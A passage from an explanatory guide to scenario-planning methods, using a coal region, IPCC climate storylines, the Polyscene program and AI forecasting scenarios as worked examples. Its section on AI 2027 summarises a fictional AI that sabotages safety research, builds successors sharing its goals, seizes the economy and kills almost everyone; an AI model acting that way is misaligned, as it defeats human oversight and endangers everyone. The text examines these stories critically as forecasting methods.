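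- A clear leader and a narrow American lead. The Centre held that, without an international agreement, one developer cannot be at least a year ahead of everyone while the best American developer is less than a year ahead of the best Chinese one. This is right if the leader is American and wrong if it is Chinese. The text explaining the rule also reverses the Centre's own definition, and describes a "narrow" lead as one of at least a year.
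- Open models without misuse. The Centre wanted to leave out futures in which anyone can download a powerful model and no large-scale misuse follows. But it coded the rule as "guardrails against misuse = 0", which means that the guardrails fail. As coded, the rule removes the futures with misuse that the Centre wanted to keep.

In the last case, the group probably followed its wording rather than its code, since one of its finished stories, "Decentralised Mayhem", features AI-driven cyberattacks. Unusually, the rule excludes harmless open models because the Centre thought misuse more relevant to policymakers, and "not because [a harmless outcome] is unlikely". The absence of such a future from the scenarios therefore doesn't mean that experts ruled it out.

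Together the four rules leave 210 combinations. The arms-race and alignment rules share a parameter, automated research, and together they allow five of the eight combinations of their three parameters. The rule about leads allows seven of eight, and the rule about open models allows three of four. No rule covers the ninth parameter, whether AI agents can do ordinary office tasks, so both of its states remain, and 5 × 7 × 3 × 2 = 210. The rules also increase the share of combinations with fast progress. AI fails to speed up research in half of the original 512 combinations, but in only 42 of the remaining 210.

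The rules cut the list to a little under half, leaving 210 combinations, and the group then used its judgement to reduce these to about ten. It picked out situations it considered essential, such as competition between the United States and China, and asked whether changing the other parameters would change what a policymaker should do. If not, it combined the variants into one story. The Centre ended with five scenarios, most of which have two endings. Some of the endings came from conversation rather than from the combinations. In the first draft, the arms race led to open conflict. Outside experts suggested that the two sides might instead settle into a long standoff, so the Centre wrote both endings.

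Listing the 512 combinations was useful because it made the group state its reasons for dropping futures, and without stated reasons nobody could have found the coding error. But the size of the initial list is weak evidence of how thoroughly anyone searched it.

### Cross-impact balance

Morphological analysis treats a pair of states as either possible or impossible, but many influences only make an outcome easier or harder. A strict carbon policy, for example, makes it harder for coal workers to stay in the region, though cheap electricity might outweigh this by attracting factories. Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle developed cross-impact balance at the University of Stuttgart and introduced it in 2006 to handle such cases. His book *Cross-Impact Balances (CIB) for Scenario Analysis* explains the method. ZIRIUS's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis Lab*, at the same university, recommends this type of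 method for systems that people understand only qualitatively and that are too complex to work through in their heads.

Experts first score how strongly each state of one factor promotes or hinders each state of another. The analyst then takes a combination, which has one chosen state per factor. For every possible state of each factor, the analyst adds up the scores it receives from the chosen states of the other factors. The combination is consistent if each chosen state has the highest total among its factor's possible states, or ties for the highest.

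Suppose the coal region's workshop looks at carbon policy, the cost of storing electricity, and whether workers stay, and agrees on these scores:

| Influence of | on strict policy | on cheap storage | on workers staying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict policy | | +2 | −1 |
| Loose policy | | −1 | +1 |
| Cheap storage | +2 | | +2 |
| Dear storage | −2 | | −2 |
| Workers staying | −1 | 0 | |
| Workers leaving | +1 | 0 | |

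The opposite states (loose policy, expensive storage, workers leaving) get the same scores with the sign reversed. Strict policy and cheap storage reinforce each other, as in the grid, and coal workers who stay vote against closures.

Take the combination of strict policy, cheap storage and workers staying. Strict policy gets +2 from cheap storage and −1 from the workers, a total of +1, so loose policy gets −1 and strict wins. Cheap storage gets +2 from strict policy and nothing from the workers. Staying gets −1 from strict policy and +2 from cheap storage, again a total of +1. Every chosen state beats its alternative, so the combination is consistent. With two states per factor and opposite signs, a combination fails as soon as one of its chosen states has a negative total:

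| Combination | Policy | Storage | Workers | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict, cheap, staying | +1 | +2 | +1 | Yes |
| Strict, cheap, leaving | +3 | +2 | −1 | No |
| Strict, dear, staying | −3 | −2 | −3 | No |
| Strict, dear, leaving | −1 | −2 | +3 | No |
| Loose, cheap, staying | −1 | −1 | +3 | No |
| Loose, cheap, leaving | −3 | −1 | −3 | No |
| Loose, dear, staying | +3 | +1 | −1 | No |
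| Loose, dear, leaving | +1 | +1 | +1 | Yes |

Two of the eight combinations remain. In one, policy and technology advance each other, and the resulting factories keep people in the region. In the other, neither advances, and high electricity bills drive away the employers who might have replaced the mines. Strict policy and workers staying slightly hinder each other, so a group using morphological analysis might have ruled out that pair, and with it the first future.

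Small changes to the scores can change the result. If the score for strict policy's effect on workers staying were −2 instead of −1, staying and leaving would tie under strict policy and cheap storage, and three combinations would pass. Analysts therefore rerun the calculation with altered scores to see which combinations still pass.

The two remaining scenarios are strict policy with cheap storage and loose policy with expensive storage. The other two combinations from the original grid are missing, which should worry the council because one of them, loose policy with cheap storage, is the sudden closure it has most reason to prepare for.

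### A test of the IPCC's storylines

The best-known use of cross-impact balance is on climate scenarios. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, published 40 scenarios of greenhouse gas emissions based on four main storylines. Each storyline covered population, the economy, technology and policy, and the IPCC's *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* called the resulting families of scenarios "equally sound".

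Schweizer and Kriegler (2012), in *Improving environmental change research with systematic techniques for qualitative scenarios*, scored how the elements of these storylines influence one another and ran the calculation. The four storylines varied widely in consistency. The calculation also ranked a very large number of combinations that the IPCC had not written up, and it showed that the IPCC's set underrepresented one type of highly carbon-intensive future.

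*Link Foundation 2008-2010 Energy Fellowship Report* describes an earlier version of the work, in which Schweizer found that some of the scenarios described self-reinforcing trends, while others were "unstable, or transition, scenarios". Certain carbon-intensive scenarios, with emissions that might exceed any in the IPCC's set, were perfectly consistent and stayed so when she changed the scores. The scenarios with the lowest carbon dioxide emissions became much more consistent when she assumed that global environmental policy had a stronger influence on energy systems.

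Schweizer concluded that the IPCC's scenarios were not equally plausible descriptions of long-term trends. That follows only if long-term trends settle into combinations that reinforce themselves. Her result for the low-emission scenarios also depends heavily on a single judgement about the power of policy, which governments disagreed about. Her more useful finding is that a mechanical search identified a carbon-intensive future to which the IPCC's writers, working from storylines, had given too little space. This holds whether or not trends settle in this way. Kemp-Benedict (2012), in *Telling better stories*, concluded that the method should be useful for the next round of climate scenarios.

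### Searching for sequences of events

Both methods produce a list of conditions at one date but do not describe how the world gets there. Polyscene, a program that Abdelwahed and colleagues presented in October 2026, searches for sequences of events. An analyst describes the starting situation, the events that can happen, what each event requires and changes, and what each actor wants. The analyst also names the drivers whose final values distinguish one scenario from another, and sets the maximum number of events in a story. The program then returns one story for each outcome it can reach within that limit.

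A toy version of the 1973 oil crisis shows how the filtering works. Five events are possible: war breaks out, the United States resupplies Israel, the oil cartel imposes an embargo, the cartel splits, and the importing country's economy grows. There are 14 possible sequences of at most three events, including one in which nothing happens. The program rejects ten because they contain a war or a split that leads to no later event. It rejects two more because they don't change the importer's ability to buy oil, which is the organisation's concern. In one of the two remaining sequences, war leads to resupply and then to an embargo. In the other, the cartel splits and the economy grows.

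Other rules require every actor to have a reason for what it does and forbid loops. The program also excludes the outcome the organisation already expects, because scenarios are meant to challenge that expectation.

In a larger case, Abdelwahed and colleagues modelled China, Iran, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States as of 1 January 2021. The drivers were whether each of the 15 pairs of countries was at war. The model had 65 types of event, from public statements to attacks, and took the initial relations mostly from a week of coded news reports. With a limit of five events, the program found eight outcomes. Five pairs went to war in at least one of them: Iran with the United States, Israel and Ukraine, and Russia with the United States and Ukraine. By the start of 2026, three of the five had fought (Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, Iran and the United States), and none of the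 other ten pairs had.

This is better than chance, since five pairs picked at random would include all three wars only about 2 percent of the time. But chance is a weak standard, because the model's starting data already marked seven pairs as hostile or tense, including the three that went to war. The program narrowed the seven to five by dropping Russia with Israel and China with the United States. The researchers also wrote the model after the wars had happened, and they do not present the comparison as a test in its own right. They counted a two-day exchange of strikes as a war, which improved the program's record on Iran.

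The program did worse on wars that overlapped. From 22 to 24 June 2025 all three wars were under way at once, but no outcome contained more than two. Raising the limit to seven events added three outcomes, including one with wars between Russia and Ukraine and between Iran and the United States, but none with three wars. Some of the stories were also odd. In the one that ends with Russia attacking Ukraine, Ukraine first asks Iran for help, whereas in reality Iran supplied drones to Russia. The program keeps only one story for each outcome, so a correct outcome is no evidence that its story explains how the outcome came about.

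A second case, on shipping routes, shows the effect of leaving an event out of the model. Drought restricted the Panama Canal from mid-2023, and the shipping company Maersk moved some cargo across Panama by rail. The program also found that ships would be diverted, but after a blockage and through the Strait of Magellan, because the model had no railway. For the Suez Canal, it found the diversion of container ships that began in December 2023, but again attributed it to a blockage rather than to the attacks on shipping in the Red Sea. It missed the stoppages of January 2024, when Tesla, Volvo, Suzuki and Michelin halted work at European plants for lack of parts and materials. In the model, a factory stops only after a disruption, three late deliveries and two withdrawals from stock, which is already more than five events. Even a budget of seven events did not produce a stoppage, because the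 model counted each late delivery separately and a slow build-up of delays used up the budget.

Abdelwahed and colleagues compare Polyscene with other attempts to automate the work. IBM's Scenario Planning Advisor uses experts' estimates of how likely various events are to find the most likely chains of events, then groups similar chains into scenarios. Polyscene does not rank its stories, so familiar futures have no advantage over strange ones, but it also gives the analyst no help deciding which deserve attention, and a model with many drivers could return hundreds. Another approach extracts a network of causes and effects from documents and simulates it, which suits gradual trends better than sudden events.

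Language models can draft scenarios directly, and the results are easier to read than Polyscene's lists of events. Abdelwahed and colleagues object that such stories often contradict themselves and contain invented facts, but the studies they cite are from 2024 and 2025, and their findings may not hold for current models. A stronger objection is that fluency doesn't guarantee consistency, whereas a program that checks each step can at least guarantee that a story obeys the scenario model's rules. A language model could propose events that the analyst forgot, such as a railway across Panama, and a program could then check the sequences, though somebody would still have to judge whether the rules are right.

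### When every expert makes the same mistake

A consistency test only compares the experts' judgements with one another. If all the members of a workshop share a mistaken belief, a scenario based on it can still pass the test.

Suppose everyone in the coal region wrongly believes that cheap electricity attracts factories and keeps workers in the region, and that expensive electricity drives them away. In fact, the factories would employ hardly anyone, so the true scores for the influence of storage on workers are zero. Two combinations still survive after the scores are corrected, but workers now leave under strict policy and cheap storage and stay under loose policy and expensive storage, the reverse of the first result. The first calculation was as consistent as the corrected one, but a council that trusted it would have planned for the opposite of what each policy does to the population.

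Asking more experts helps only if they do not share the belief. Two groups can fill in the scores separately and compare them, which shows where they disagree but not where both are wrong. They can look for shared errors by checking the scores against records from other coal regions, such as how many people stayed after the mines closed and how many jobs the new factories provided.

### Passing through inconsistent states

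A combination that fails the consistency test may still occur, even if the scores are correct. Suppose the region starts with loose policy, expensive storage and workers leaving, and ends with strict policy, cheap storage and workers staying. Both combinations are consistent by the group's original scores, but if the three factors change one at a time, the region has to pass through two inconsistent combinations between them.

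Suppose an invention abroad makes storage cheap. The region then has loose policy, cheap storage and workers leaving, and the totals for all three chosen states are negative. The scores favour a move to strict policy and then a return of workers as factories open, but they don't measure how long this takes. A government may need ten years to change its policy, and people who have sold their houses do not come back in the year a factory opens. The region could spend much of the time until 2060 in combinations that fail the test, and the sudden closure of 2038 falls in that period.

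The council can still use the test if, for each rejected combination, the group asks what could bring it about and what would keep it in place, such as a long contract, a divided parliament or a power station that is not yet paid off. If the group finds nothing, it can drop the combination. A combination that could last for several years belongs in a story as a stage that the region passes through, with one cause for its beginning and another for its end.

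## Writing the path from the present to the end state

The coal region's council has to make its decisions within two years, and it can't tell from a description of 2060 what will matter in 2028. Somebody has to write out the events that lead from the present to that end state.

### Causes, motives and turning points

In the future with loose policy and cheap storage, the owner of the power stations closes them in 2038, and most working people in 2060 look after the old. The planner starts with what nobody can change any more. The stations' boilers will need an expensive overhaul in 2042, and the owner will pay for it only if the stations are making money. The population's ageing is also fixed, so there can't be a young workforce in 2050 unless people move in, and the planner would have to explain why they did.

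Next she puts the events in order, because the order can change their effects. If house prices fall before the pensioners arrive, the families who leave lose their savings. If the pensioners arrive first, those families sell at a good price, and some may leave sooner because of it.

Every decision in the story needs a motive that the person or firm making it would have at that date. "Storage got cheap, so the stations closed" leaves out the owner, who will compare the cost of running the stations with the cost of closing them. The cost of closing includes restoring the mined land, so the planner needs to know roughly how much that will cost before she can decide when the stations close in her scenario.

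Finally, the writer marks the turning points, where someone had a real choice or chance could have changed the outcome, and notes beside each step what would have stopped it. If she can't think of anything, either the step is inevitable or she doesn't understand its cause. A step that a dozen ordinary events would have stopped is uncertain, and so is everything after it.

### Niches, regimes and outside pressure

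An energy system changes slowly because laws, skills and habits have to change along with the machines. Researchers call such a change a transition, and many of them describe it with the multi-level perspective, which the Dutch researcher Frank Geels set out in 2002. It has three levels:

- A niche is a protected place where people can use something new before it can compete on ordinary terms, such as a village that runs on solar panels and batteries with the help of a grant.
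- The regime is the established way of doing things. In the coal region it includes the mines and power stations, grid rules written for large plants, the miners' union and the school that teaches mining.
- The landscape is the outside world that nobody in the system controls, such as an ageing population or the price of oil.

*The Role of Big Data on Smart Grid Transition* (2017), which applies the idea to electricity networks, describes a regime as stable until pressure from the landscape, the niches and the regime itself lets a new arrangement replace it. A better technology is rarely enough on its own. The route can also be indirect, as in Geels's 2005 study of the move from horse-drawn carriages to cars between 1860 and 1930. Cities had trouble with the cost and dirt of horses, but electric trams took over much of the horses' work before cars did. Trams and bicycles got people used to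 faster travel and to streets meant for traffic, while early cars survived through racing and touring. A scenario writer in 1880 who knew only that cars would replace carriages would probably have left out the tram.

Geels and several colleagues turned the perspective into a method of writing called the sociotechnical scenario. For each period, the writer describes what happens at all three levels and how they affect one another. If solar power with batteries takes over in 2035, the writer has to show not only that it improved but also which weakness in the coal regime it exploited, who in the regime fought back, and why they failed.

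The perspective is better for finding missing causes than for setting dates. *From Critical Transitions to Sustainability Transformations* (2026) points out that it relies mostly on metaphor and case studies and has no formal model that could anticipate when a new regime will overtake the old one. The best-known cases, such as cars and steamships, are also transitions that happened, so a planner who has read only about those may forget how many niches never grow into a new regime.

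### Lock-in, delay and S-shaped adoption

Past investment often makes it cheapest to keep investing in the same things, which is called lock-in. In the coal region, the power stations use nearly all the capacity of the high-voltage lines. Solar developers would have to wait years for new lines, so they build elsewhere, and the region stays dependent on coal while the rest of the country changes.

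Delay is the time between a cause and its effect. A government may take three years to pass a law and a company five to build a factory. Writers tend to leave out these delays, because a story reads better if people act at once.

New technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve: slowly at first, then fast, then slowly again. In the simplest version, the logistic curve, growth is proportional both to the share already reached and to the share still missing:

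share in year t = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

Here L is the ceiling, k sets the speed and m is the year in which the share reaches half the ceiling. Suppose stored solar power supplies 2 percent of the country's electricity in 2031 and 10 percent in 2035. With a ceiling of 100 percent, the curve through those points reaches 28 percent in 2038 and 48 percent in 2040. A straight line through the same points reaches only 16 and 20 percent in those years, so a planner who used it would have the coal stations close far too late.

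A planner can't read the curve's ceiling from the early years. With a ceiling of 60 percent, the curve would pass through the same two points and reach 26 percent in 2038, almost the same as before, but only 39 percent in 2040. The planner has to argue for the ceiling separately, for instance from how much electricity the country needs in a dark week in winter.

### The coal region from 2026 to 2060

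With these pieces, the planner can write the path in five steps.

| Years | What happens | Cause | What would have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026–2031 | The government drops its plan to set a closing date for coal. | The governing coalition would lose its majority without the mining districts. | A court ruling that obliges the government to cut emissions |
| 2032–2035 | Stored solar power becomes cheaper than coal power, but developers build the solar farms elsewhere. | Foreign battery makers have built too many factories for electric cars and sell the surplus cheaply. The coal stations occupy the region's grid connections. | A high import duty on batteries |
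| 2036–2038 | The stations lose money for two years, and the owner closes them in 2038. | A supply contract covers part of the losses until the end of 2037. After that, the losses exceed what the owner saves by putting off the restoration of the land. | A national payment to keep the stations in reserve |
| 2039–2046 | Young families leave, and house prices halve. | About 9,000 coal jobs have gone. Families sell early because they expect prices to fall further. The government creates a rescue fund in 2041, but the first factory it pays for opens only in 2046. | A large employer that opens before 2040 |
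| 2047–2060 | Pensioners buy the houses, and care becomes the main source of work. | Retired people in the cities can sell a flat, buy a house here and live on the difference. | A deep cut in national funding for hospitals |

Storage spreads gradually, but the power stations close suddenly, because a station that loses money in every month of the year closes completely. Loose policy and cheap storage can last together on this path, although the combination failed the workshop's consistency test. After 2038 the stations have already shut, so the country's politicians have no reason to pass a law against them.

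None of the steps in the table is an action by the council, so the council can test its options against each one. Buying the land around the stations would do nothing about foreign batteries, but it might bring a factory to the old grid connections before 2046. The last step needs a note, because the council could also stop it by shrinking the hospital.

### Branching from a shared opening

If the council reads only this path, it may conclude that nothing else could happen. One remedy is to write several stories that start the same way and diverge at a turning point. The region's four futures could be the same until 2030, then split over whether the government sets a closing date, and again over the cost of storage. Five turning points with two outcomes each would give 32 endings, so the planner should branch only where the council would act differently depending on the outcome.

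The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI Possible Futures* also uses branches. Its scenarios differ first in whether AI progress is fast or gradual and whether one actor or several control it. Each scenario then splits into two paths.

A branch shows readers which event separates a good outcome from a bad one and how much time they have before it happens. But it also makes everything before the branch look certain. If the region's four stories all open with the same coalition winning the next election, adding more endings will not prepare the council for that coalition's defeat.

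### One detailed forward path: AI 2027

Another approach is to start from the present and keep asking what would happen next. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues wrote *AI 2027* (2025) this way. They began with the period up to mid-2025, then wrote the next period, and so on until they reached an ending, without aiming for a particular one. They scrapped the draft and started again many times. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players take the parts of governments and companies, and on comments from more than 100 people.

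The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that uses AI to speed up its own research. By early 2026 its algorithms improve 50 percent faster than they would without AI, and a year later its model Agent-2 can triple the pace. In February 2027 China steals the file of numbers that makes up Agent-2. AI takes over all of the company's coding that spring, and within about a year it is superintelligent, meaning much better than the best humans at every mental task. Meanwhile, staff find signs that the AI is sabotaging safety research, and somebody leaks the findings to the New York Times. A committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down.

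The story branches at this vote. In the "race" ending, which the team wrote first and thought more likely, the AI builds successors that share its goals, gains control of the economy and in 2030 kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending, the company switches to a safer design, and its AI turns out to share human goals.

Eli Lifland, a co-author of AI 2027, said in the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the team had tried to write a good ending that would still work if two or three months were not enough to make the AI safe. They could not find political assumptions for it that seemed realistic. This was one of the project's most useful results because it identified a difficulty that a list of policy proposals might have hidden. It does not prove that no such path exists.

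A single forward path doesn't show how confident its writers are in each part. According to Lifland, the AI 2027 team put the chance of an AI having the specific goals it has in the story at perhaps 10 or 20 percent, and chose those goals because they had to choose something. They also considered the forecast up to the end of 2026 much better grounded than the rest, but the later months are at least as detailed. The date is also partly a product of the method. Kokotajlo's median for the arrival of AI like the story's was about 2027 when the work began and had moved later by publication. Shifting the whole story by a year would have taken a great deal of work, so the team kept the original date, which most of them still thought was one of the most likely years.

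### Working back from a goal

Writers of normative scenarios often use backcasting. They start with the future they want, ask what would have to be in place just before it, and repeat the question for each earlier stage until they reach the present. The Canadian researcher John Robinson named the method in 1982, in work on energy policy.

Suppose the coal region's council wants new factories to be hiring on the day the power stations close in 2038. If a factory takes five years to build, construction must start by 2033. If the builder first needs a new grid connection that takes eight years, someone should have applied for it by 2025. The council has already missed that deadline, which it would probably not have noticed by working forwards. It now has to find a quicker connection, get the closure postponed or plan for a gap. A backcast like this includes the council's own actions, so it can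 serve as a plan but not as a neutral background for comparing plans.

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit that published *AI 2027*, released *AI 2040: Plan A*, a plan written as a story. It is presented as "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the story, government action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes the plan's stages. Its author, Scott Alexander, wrote some of Plan A's text but is not listed as one of the plan's authors. The United States proposes joint regulation of AI to China, which accepts partly because it is losing the race. Together they control the supply of new chips, locate an estimated 98.5 percent of existing ones and inspect each other's data centres. In the early 2030s, both countries raise a shared limit on AI capabilities. In the mid-2030s, they stop at systems about as capable as the best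 human experts and use them to work on making AI safe. They move on to superintelligence only when they are confident of the result.

The scenario gives the two countries a deadline as well as a speed limit because of what could go wrong. Treaties tend to collapse within decades, and whoever hides the missing 1.5 percent of chips might need little more than ten years to build something dangerous.

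This is backcasting only in a loose sense. Kokotajlo told Lawfare, in a podcast interview, that the story starts in the present, moves forward year by year and "just sort of assumes the government does what we recommend". But the goal influenced the path, and at one point the writers did work backwards. According to the AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, they wanted the two countries to agree on a pause before AI could outperform human programmers. Then they noticed that neither country could check whether the other was complying, because much of the technology for doing so did not exist. They added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop it, and moved it up their own list of policy priorities.

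It is harder to tell from such a story whether anyone would take the steps. Zvi reports in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that Richard Ngo, who commented on drafts, objected that readers can't separate what the writers hope for from what they included for realism. The group answers this with a supplement that separates the two. Kokotajlo has also come to doubt the order of events. In the story, almost nothing important happens before the deal with China, but he told Lawfare that serious domestic rules would probably come first and make the deal easier to get.

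### Asking what would have happened otherwise

A claim about what would have stopped a step is a counterfactual, and historians have long argued about which counterfactuals to take seriously. Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin proposed six tests in *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics* (1996). The claim should state clearly what changes and what follows. The conditions it depends on should be compatible with one another, which they call cotenability. It should change as little of the known history as possible, agree with both well-established theory and well-established statistics, and have further implications that someone can check against other evidence.

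The theft of Agent-2 is a good step to apply them to. A reader might think that without the theft, the committee would have felt safe enough to slow down.

The claim needs a definite result, since "slow down" could mean a week's review or a year's halt. A better version is that if the spies had failed in February 2027, the committee would have stopped work on the newest model for at least six months. The length matters because the best Chinese company is about six months behind OpenBrain in mid-2026, before the theft. If the lead had stayed that short, the halt would have used up all of it.

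Cotenability is harder to satisfy. If the spies failed, the obvious reason would be better security at OpenBrain. But in the story the security staff can't adopt measures that would slow research, and the simplest reliable defence, cutting the data centres' fast outside connections, would make large file transfers impractical. A company secure enough to stop the theft might therefore have had a smaller lead to protect, so the reader can't remove the theft and assume that OpenBrain would have moved just as fast.

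The rule about rewriting little suggests a better alternative. In mid-2026 Kokotajlo and colleagues have China's leaders wonder whether to steal the weaker Agent-1 at once or wait, because they may get only one chance. If they don't wait, OpenBrain tightens its security months earlier and Agent-2 may stay safe. This changes one decision and leaves the spies, the company and the rivalry as they were. (Tetlock and Belkin had real history in mind. For a story about the future, the known facts are those at the time of writing, plus whatever has already happened in the story.)

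The theft also happens before the story branches, so it is part of both endings. The committee votes for a slowdown in only one of them, so the theft can't settle the vote by itself. Anyone who thinks the theft is decisive needs to explain why the committee votes differently in the other.

The deal with China in *AI 2040* has a cotenability problem. Each country might plausibly sign some deal, but the scenario needs both to accept the same terms. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that China would sign because it gains access to American algorithms and time to catch up, and that these are the terms Washington is most likely to reject. A deal that kept a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like containment.

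### Faults to look for

Some stories depend on convenient accidents. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, from MIRI, a research institute that is deeply pessimistic about superintelligence, finds "a lot of wildly optimistic miracles" in the slowdown ending. Real history is full of luck, so a scenario can include some, but it is a fault if the luck always comes where the writer needs it. In the coal region's path, a surplus of foreign batteries arrives just in time to make storage cheap by 2035. The planner should check whether ordinary falls in cost would have had the same effect a few years later, in which case the story doesn't need the surplus.

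Another fault is an actor who never responds to what others do. The AI Futures Project recommends asking of each stage, "Is the world in equilibrium?", meaning whether everyone has already done what best serves their interests, given what the others are doing. Tabletop exercises help because each player looks after one role, and few players will do nothing while someone else ruins their plans. *AI 2040*, though, includes little resistance from the leading AI companies. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* notes that the writers expect strong opposition but don't explore it, because they assume that the United States acts well. The equilibrium question also has limits, since some leaders act from ego or whim, as a reader of the group's post objected. Writers should give such a leader the motives that person has shown, even if those motives go against the national interest.

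A scenario can also make change too smooth. Lifland gave AXRP the example of an extraordinary event with a 3 percent chance of happening in any one month. A writer who always picks the most likely next step will never include it. But the chance that it happens at least once in three years is 1 − 0.97³⁶, or about 67 percent, so a path without the event is less likely than one with it. Lifland thought *AI 2027* probably still had too few strange events, but adding them makes a scenario easier to criticize, because any particular one is improbable.

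Institutions in a story can also adjust too smoothly. In *AI 2040*, the American government pays every citizen $25,000 in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for falling prices. Even if the economy could produce that much, a 64-fold rise in two years would set off fights over who qualifies and who pays. Astral Codex Ten calls this part of the plan a "pleasant fantasy".

A plot that depends on a hero or villain is easier to spot. In *AI 2040* the hero is the American government, which, in Alexander's words, is wise "by narrative fiat", while its rivals have to behave believably. That is fair in a recommendation if readers know about it, but a forecast would be assuming what it needs to show. The planner can test for this dependence by replacing the character with an ordinary person or institution in the same position. Suppose a greedy owner closes the coal region's power stations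 early. If only a greedy owner would do this, the council has learned little. If any owner with the same contract and restoration bill would have closed them in 2038, the council should find out the contract's end date.

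## Adding numbers and models to a story

In one of the coal region's scenarios, most working people in 2060 look after old people. Nobody has checked whether this is possible. Suppose the region has 240,000 people in 2060, of whom 96,000 are pensioners and 90,000 have jobs. If there is one carer for every six pensioners, there are 16,000 care jobs, or 18 percent of all jobs. For care to make up half of all jobs, the region would need 270,000 pensioners, which is more than its whole population.

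The timing is also wrong. People who retire to the region at 67 seldom need much care before they are 80, so those who arrive in 2047 add little to the demand for care until about 2060. The planner has to rewrite the ending so that in the 2050s the newcomers mostly create work for builders, shops and restaurants, and demand for care is still rising when the story ends. The council should know this before it shrinks the hospital.

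### Story and simulation

The environmental scientist Joseph Alcamo gave this exchange between words and numbers the name "story and simulation". It has four steps, which the group repeats until the story and the numbers agree:

1. A group writes its stories in words.
2. Experts turn the words into inputs for a model, so that "slow growth" becomes, say, 1 percent a year.
3. Modellers run the model, which returns quantities such as jobs, emissions or land use.
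4. The group compares these results with the stories. Where they conflict, it revises the story, the inputs or the model.

The second step leaves a lot of room for arbitrary choices. If one expert takes "slow growth" to mean 0.5 percent a year and another takes it to mean 1.5 percent, the region's economy grows by 18 percent over 34 years in one model and by 66 percent in the other. The fourth step also needs judgement, because the error may be in the model rather than the story. If a model of the region has no way for outsiders to buy houses there, its population will keep falling whatever the story says about pensioners, and the model should change.

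### Three rounds of climate scenarios

Climate researchers have combined stories and models on a large scale three times, and each time they changed the order of the work.

The IPCC's emissions scenarios of 2000 began as storylines, which six modelling teams then put numbers to. For each storyline, one team's version served as the standard and was called the marker. The same storyline could lead to very different emissions. In the one with the fastest economic growth, the version that ran on fossil fuels emitted about seven times as much carbon dioxide in 2100 as the version that ran on newer technologies.

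This order was slow, because climate modellers had to wait for the emissions, and researchers studying floods and harvests had to wait for the climate results. In the next round, the groups worked in parallel. One group chose four levels of extra heating in 2100, measured in watts per square metre, so that the climate modellers could begin. Others wrote five stories about society, the shared socioeconomic pathways (SSPs), and demographers and economists turned them into figures for population and income. Modelling teams then looked for climate policies that would bring each story to each level of heating. SSP5-8.5, for example, is the fifth story, rapid growth powered by fossil fuels, with 8.5 watts. Some combinations failed; no team could, for example, get the third story, a world of rival nations, down to 2.6 watts.

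Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, recall that the work still took about five years from the first emissions data to the last climate runs, by which time several of the projected years had already passed.

Their own paper describes the scenarios for the current round, in which climate centres around the world again run the same experiments. This time the designers started from emissions:

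| Scenario | Emissions |
|---|---|
| High | As high as is plausible if governments roll back climate policy |
| High-to-Low | Close to High until mid-century, then down to net zero carbon dioxide by 2100 |
| Medium | What follows if the policies of 2025 stay in place |
| Medium-to-Low | The same as Medium until 2040, then down to net zero carbon dioxide by 2100 |
| Low | Low enough that warming probably stays below 2°C |
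| Very Low | Low enough to bring warming back to 1.5°C by 2100 after the smallest plausible overshoot |
| Low-to-Negative | A later start and a larger overshoot, then net removal of greenhouse gases to return to 1.5°C |

These descriptions are mostly in words. Several teams turned each one into numbers with integrated assessment models, which combine energy, the economy and land use, and a working group picked one model run per scenario as the marker. The teams tried the High scenario with both the third and the fifth SSP and got similar emissions. They chose the third, a world of rival nations, because adapting to climate change is hard there, which makes the damage more interesting to study. They used the fifth for High-to-Low because its fast technological progress and strong international institutions would let the world change course quickly. The two scenarios have about the same emissions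 until mid-century, but they use different SSPs, so a reader should not treat them as one world that branches in 2050.

The range has also narrowed. Van Vuuren and colleagues now consider the emissions of SSP5-8.5 implausible because of cheaper renewable energy, new climate policies and recent emission trends. At the low end, according to *GCMagicc v1* (2026), which presents a fast substitute for full climate models, researchers no longer think it feasible to stay below 1.5°C with little or no overshoot. The paper calls the change at the high end the starker of the two. The designers expect the seven scenarios to lead to between 1.5 and almost 3.5°C of warming by 2100, and attach no probabilities to the scenarios. The IAM Consortium's *Scenarios for CMIP7* warns that warming could still exceed 4°C, because it is uncertain how strongly the climate responds to a given amount of emissions.

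### What a model adds

A model can check whether the quantities in a story add up, as the count of carers did for the coal region. The High climate scenario had to pass a similar check. In it, the world burns considerably more coal, oil and gas than its known reserves, meaning deposits that companies can extract at today's prices with today's technology, but considerably less than the estimated total in the ground. The story is therefore possible only if higher prices or better technology make much more of that total worth extracting, so its writer has to include one or the other.

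A model can also represent feedback, in which an effect changes its cause. In earlier rounds, the organisers gave climate models the amount of carbon dioxide in the air. In the current round, they give most models only the emissions, and the models calculate how much of the gas oceans and forests absorb, which depends on the warming. Van Vuuren and colleagues expect this to widen the range of results. A better model can produce a less precise answer because it includes an uncertainty that the old one left out.

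The emissions scenarios deliberately leave out one large feedback, the damage climate change does to farms, energy use and economic growth. Other researchers will use the results to estimate that damage, and would count it twice if the scenarios already included it. Today's integrated assessment models could also represent only part of it. The omission matters most for the High scenario, where the damage would be greatest. The designers acknowledge that they can call this scenario plausible only by assuming no such damage.

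### Feedback and delay in World3

*The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 book by Donella Meadows and three colleagues, is the classic example of feedback combined with delay. Their computer model, World3, tracked the world's population, industry, food, pollution and non-renewable resources from 1900 to 2100. Two feedback loops drive growth in the model: more people have more children, and more factories produce more machines for new factories.

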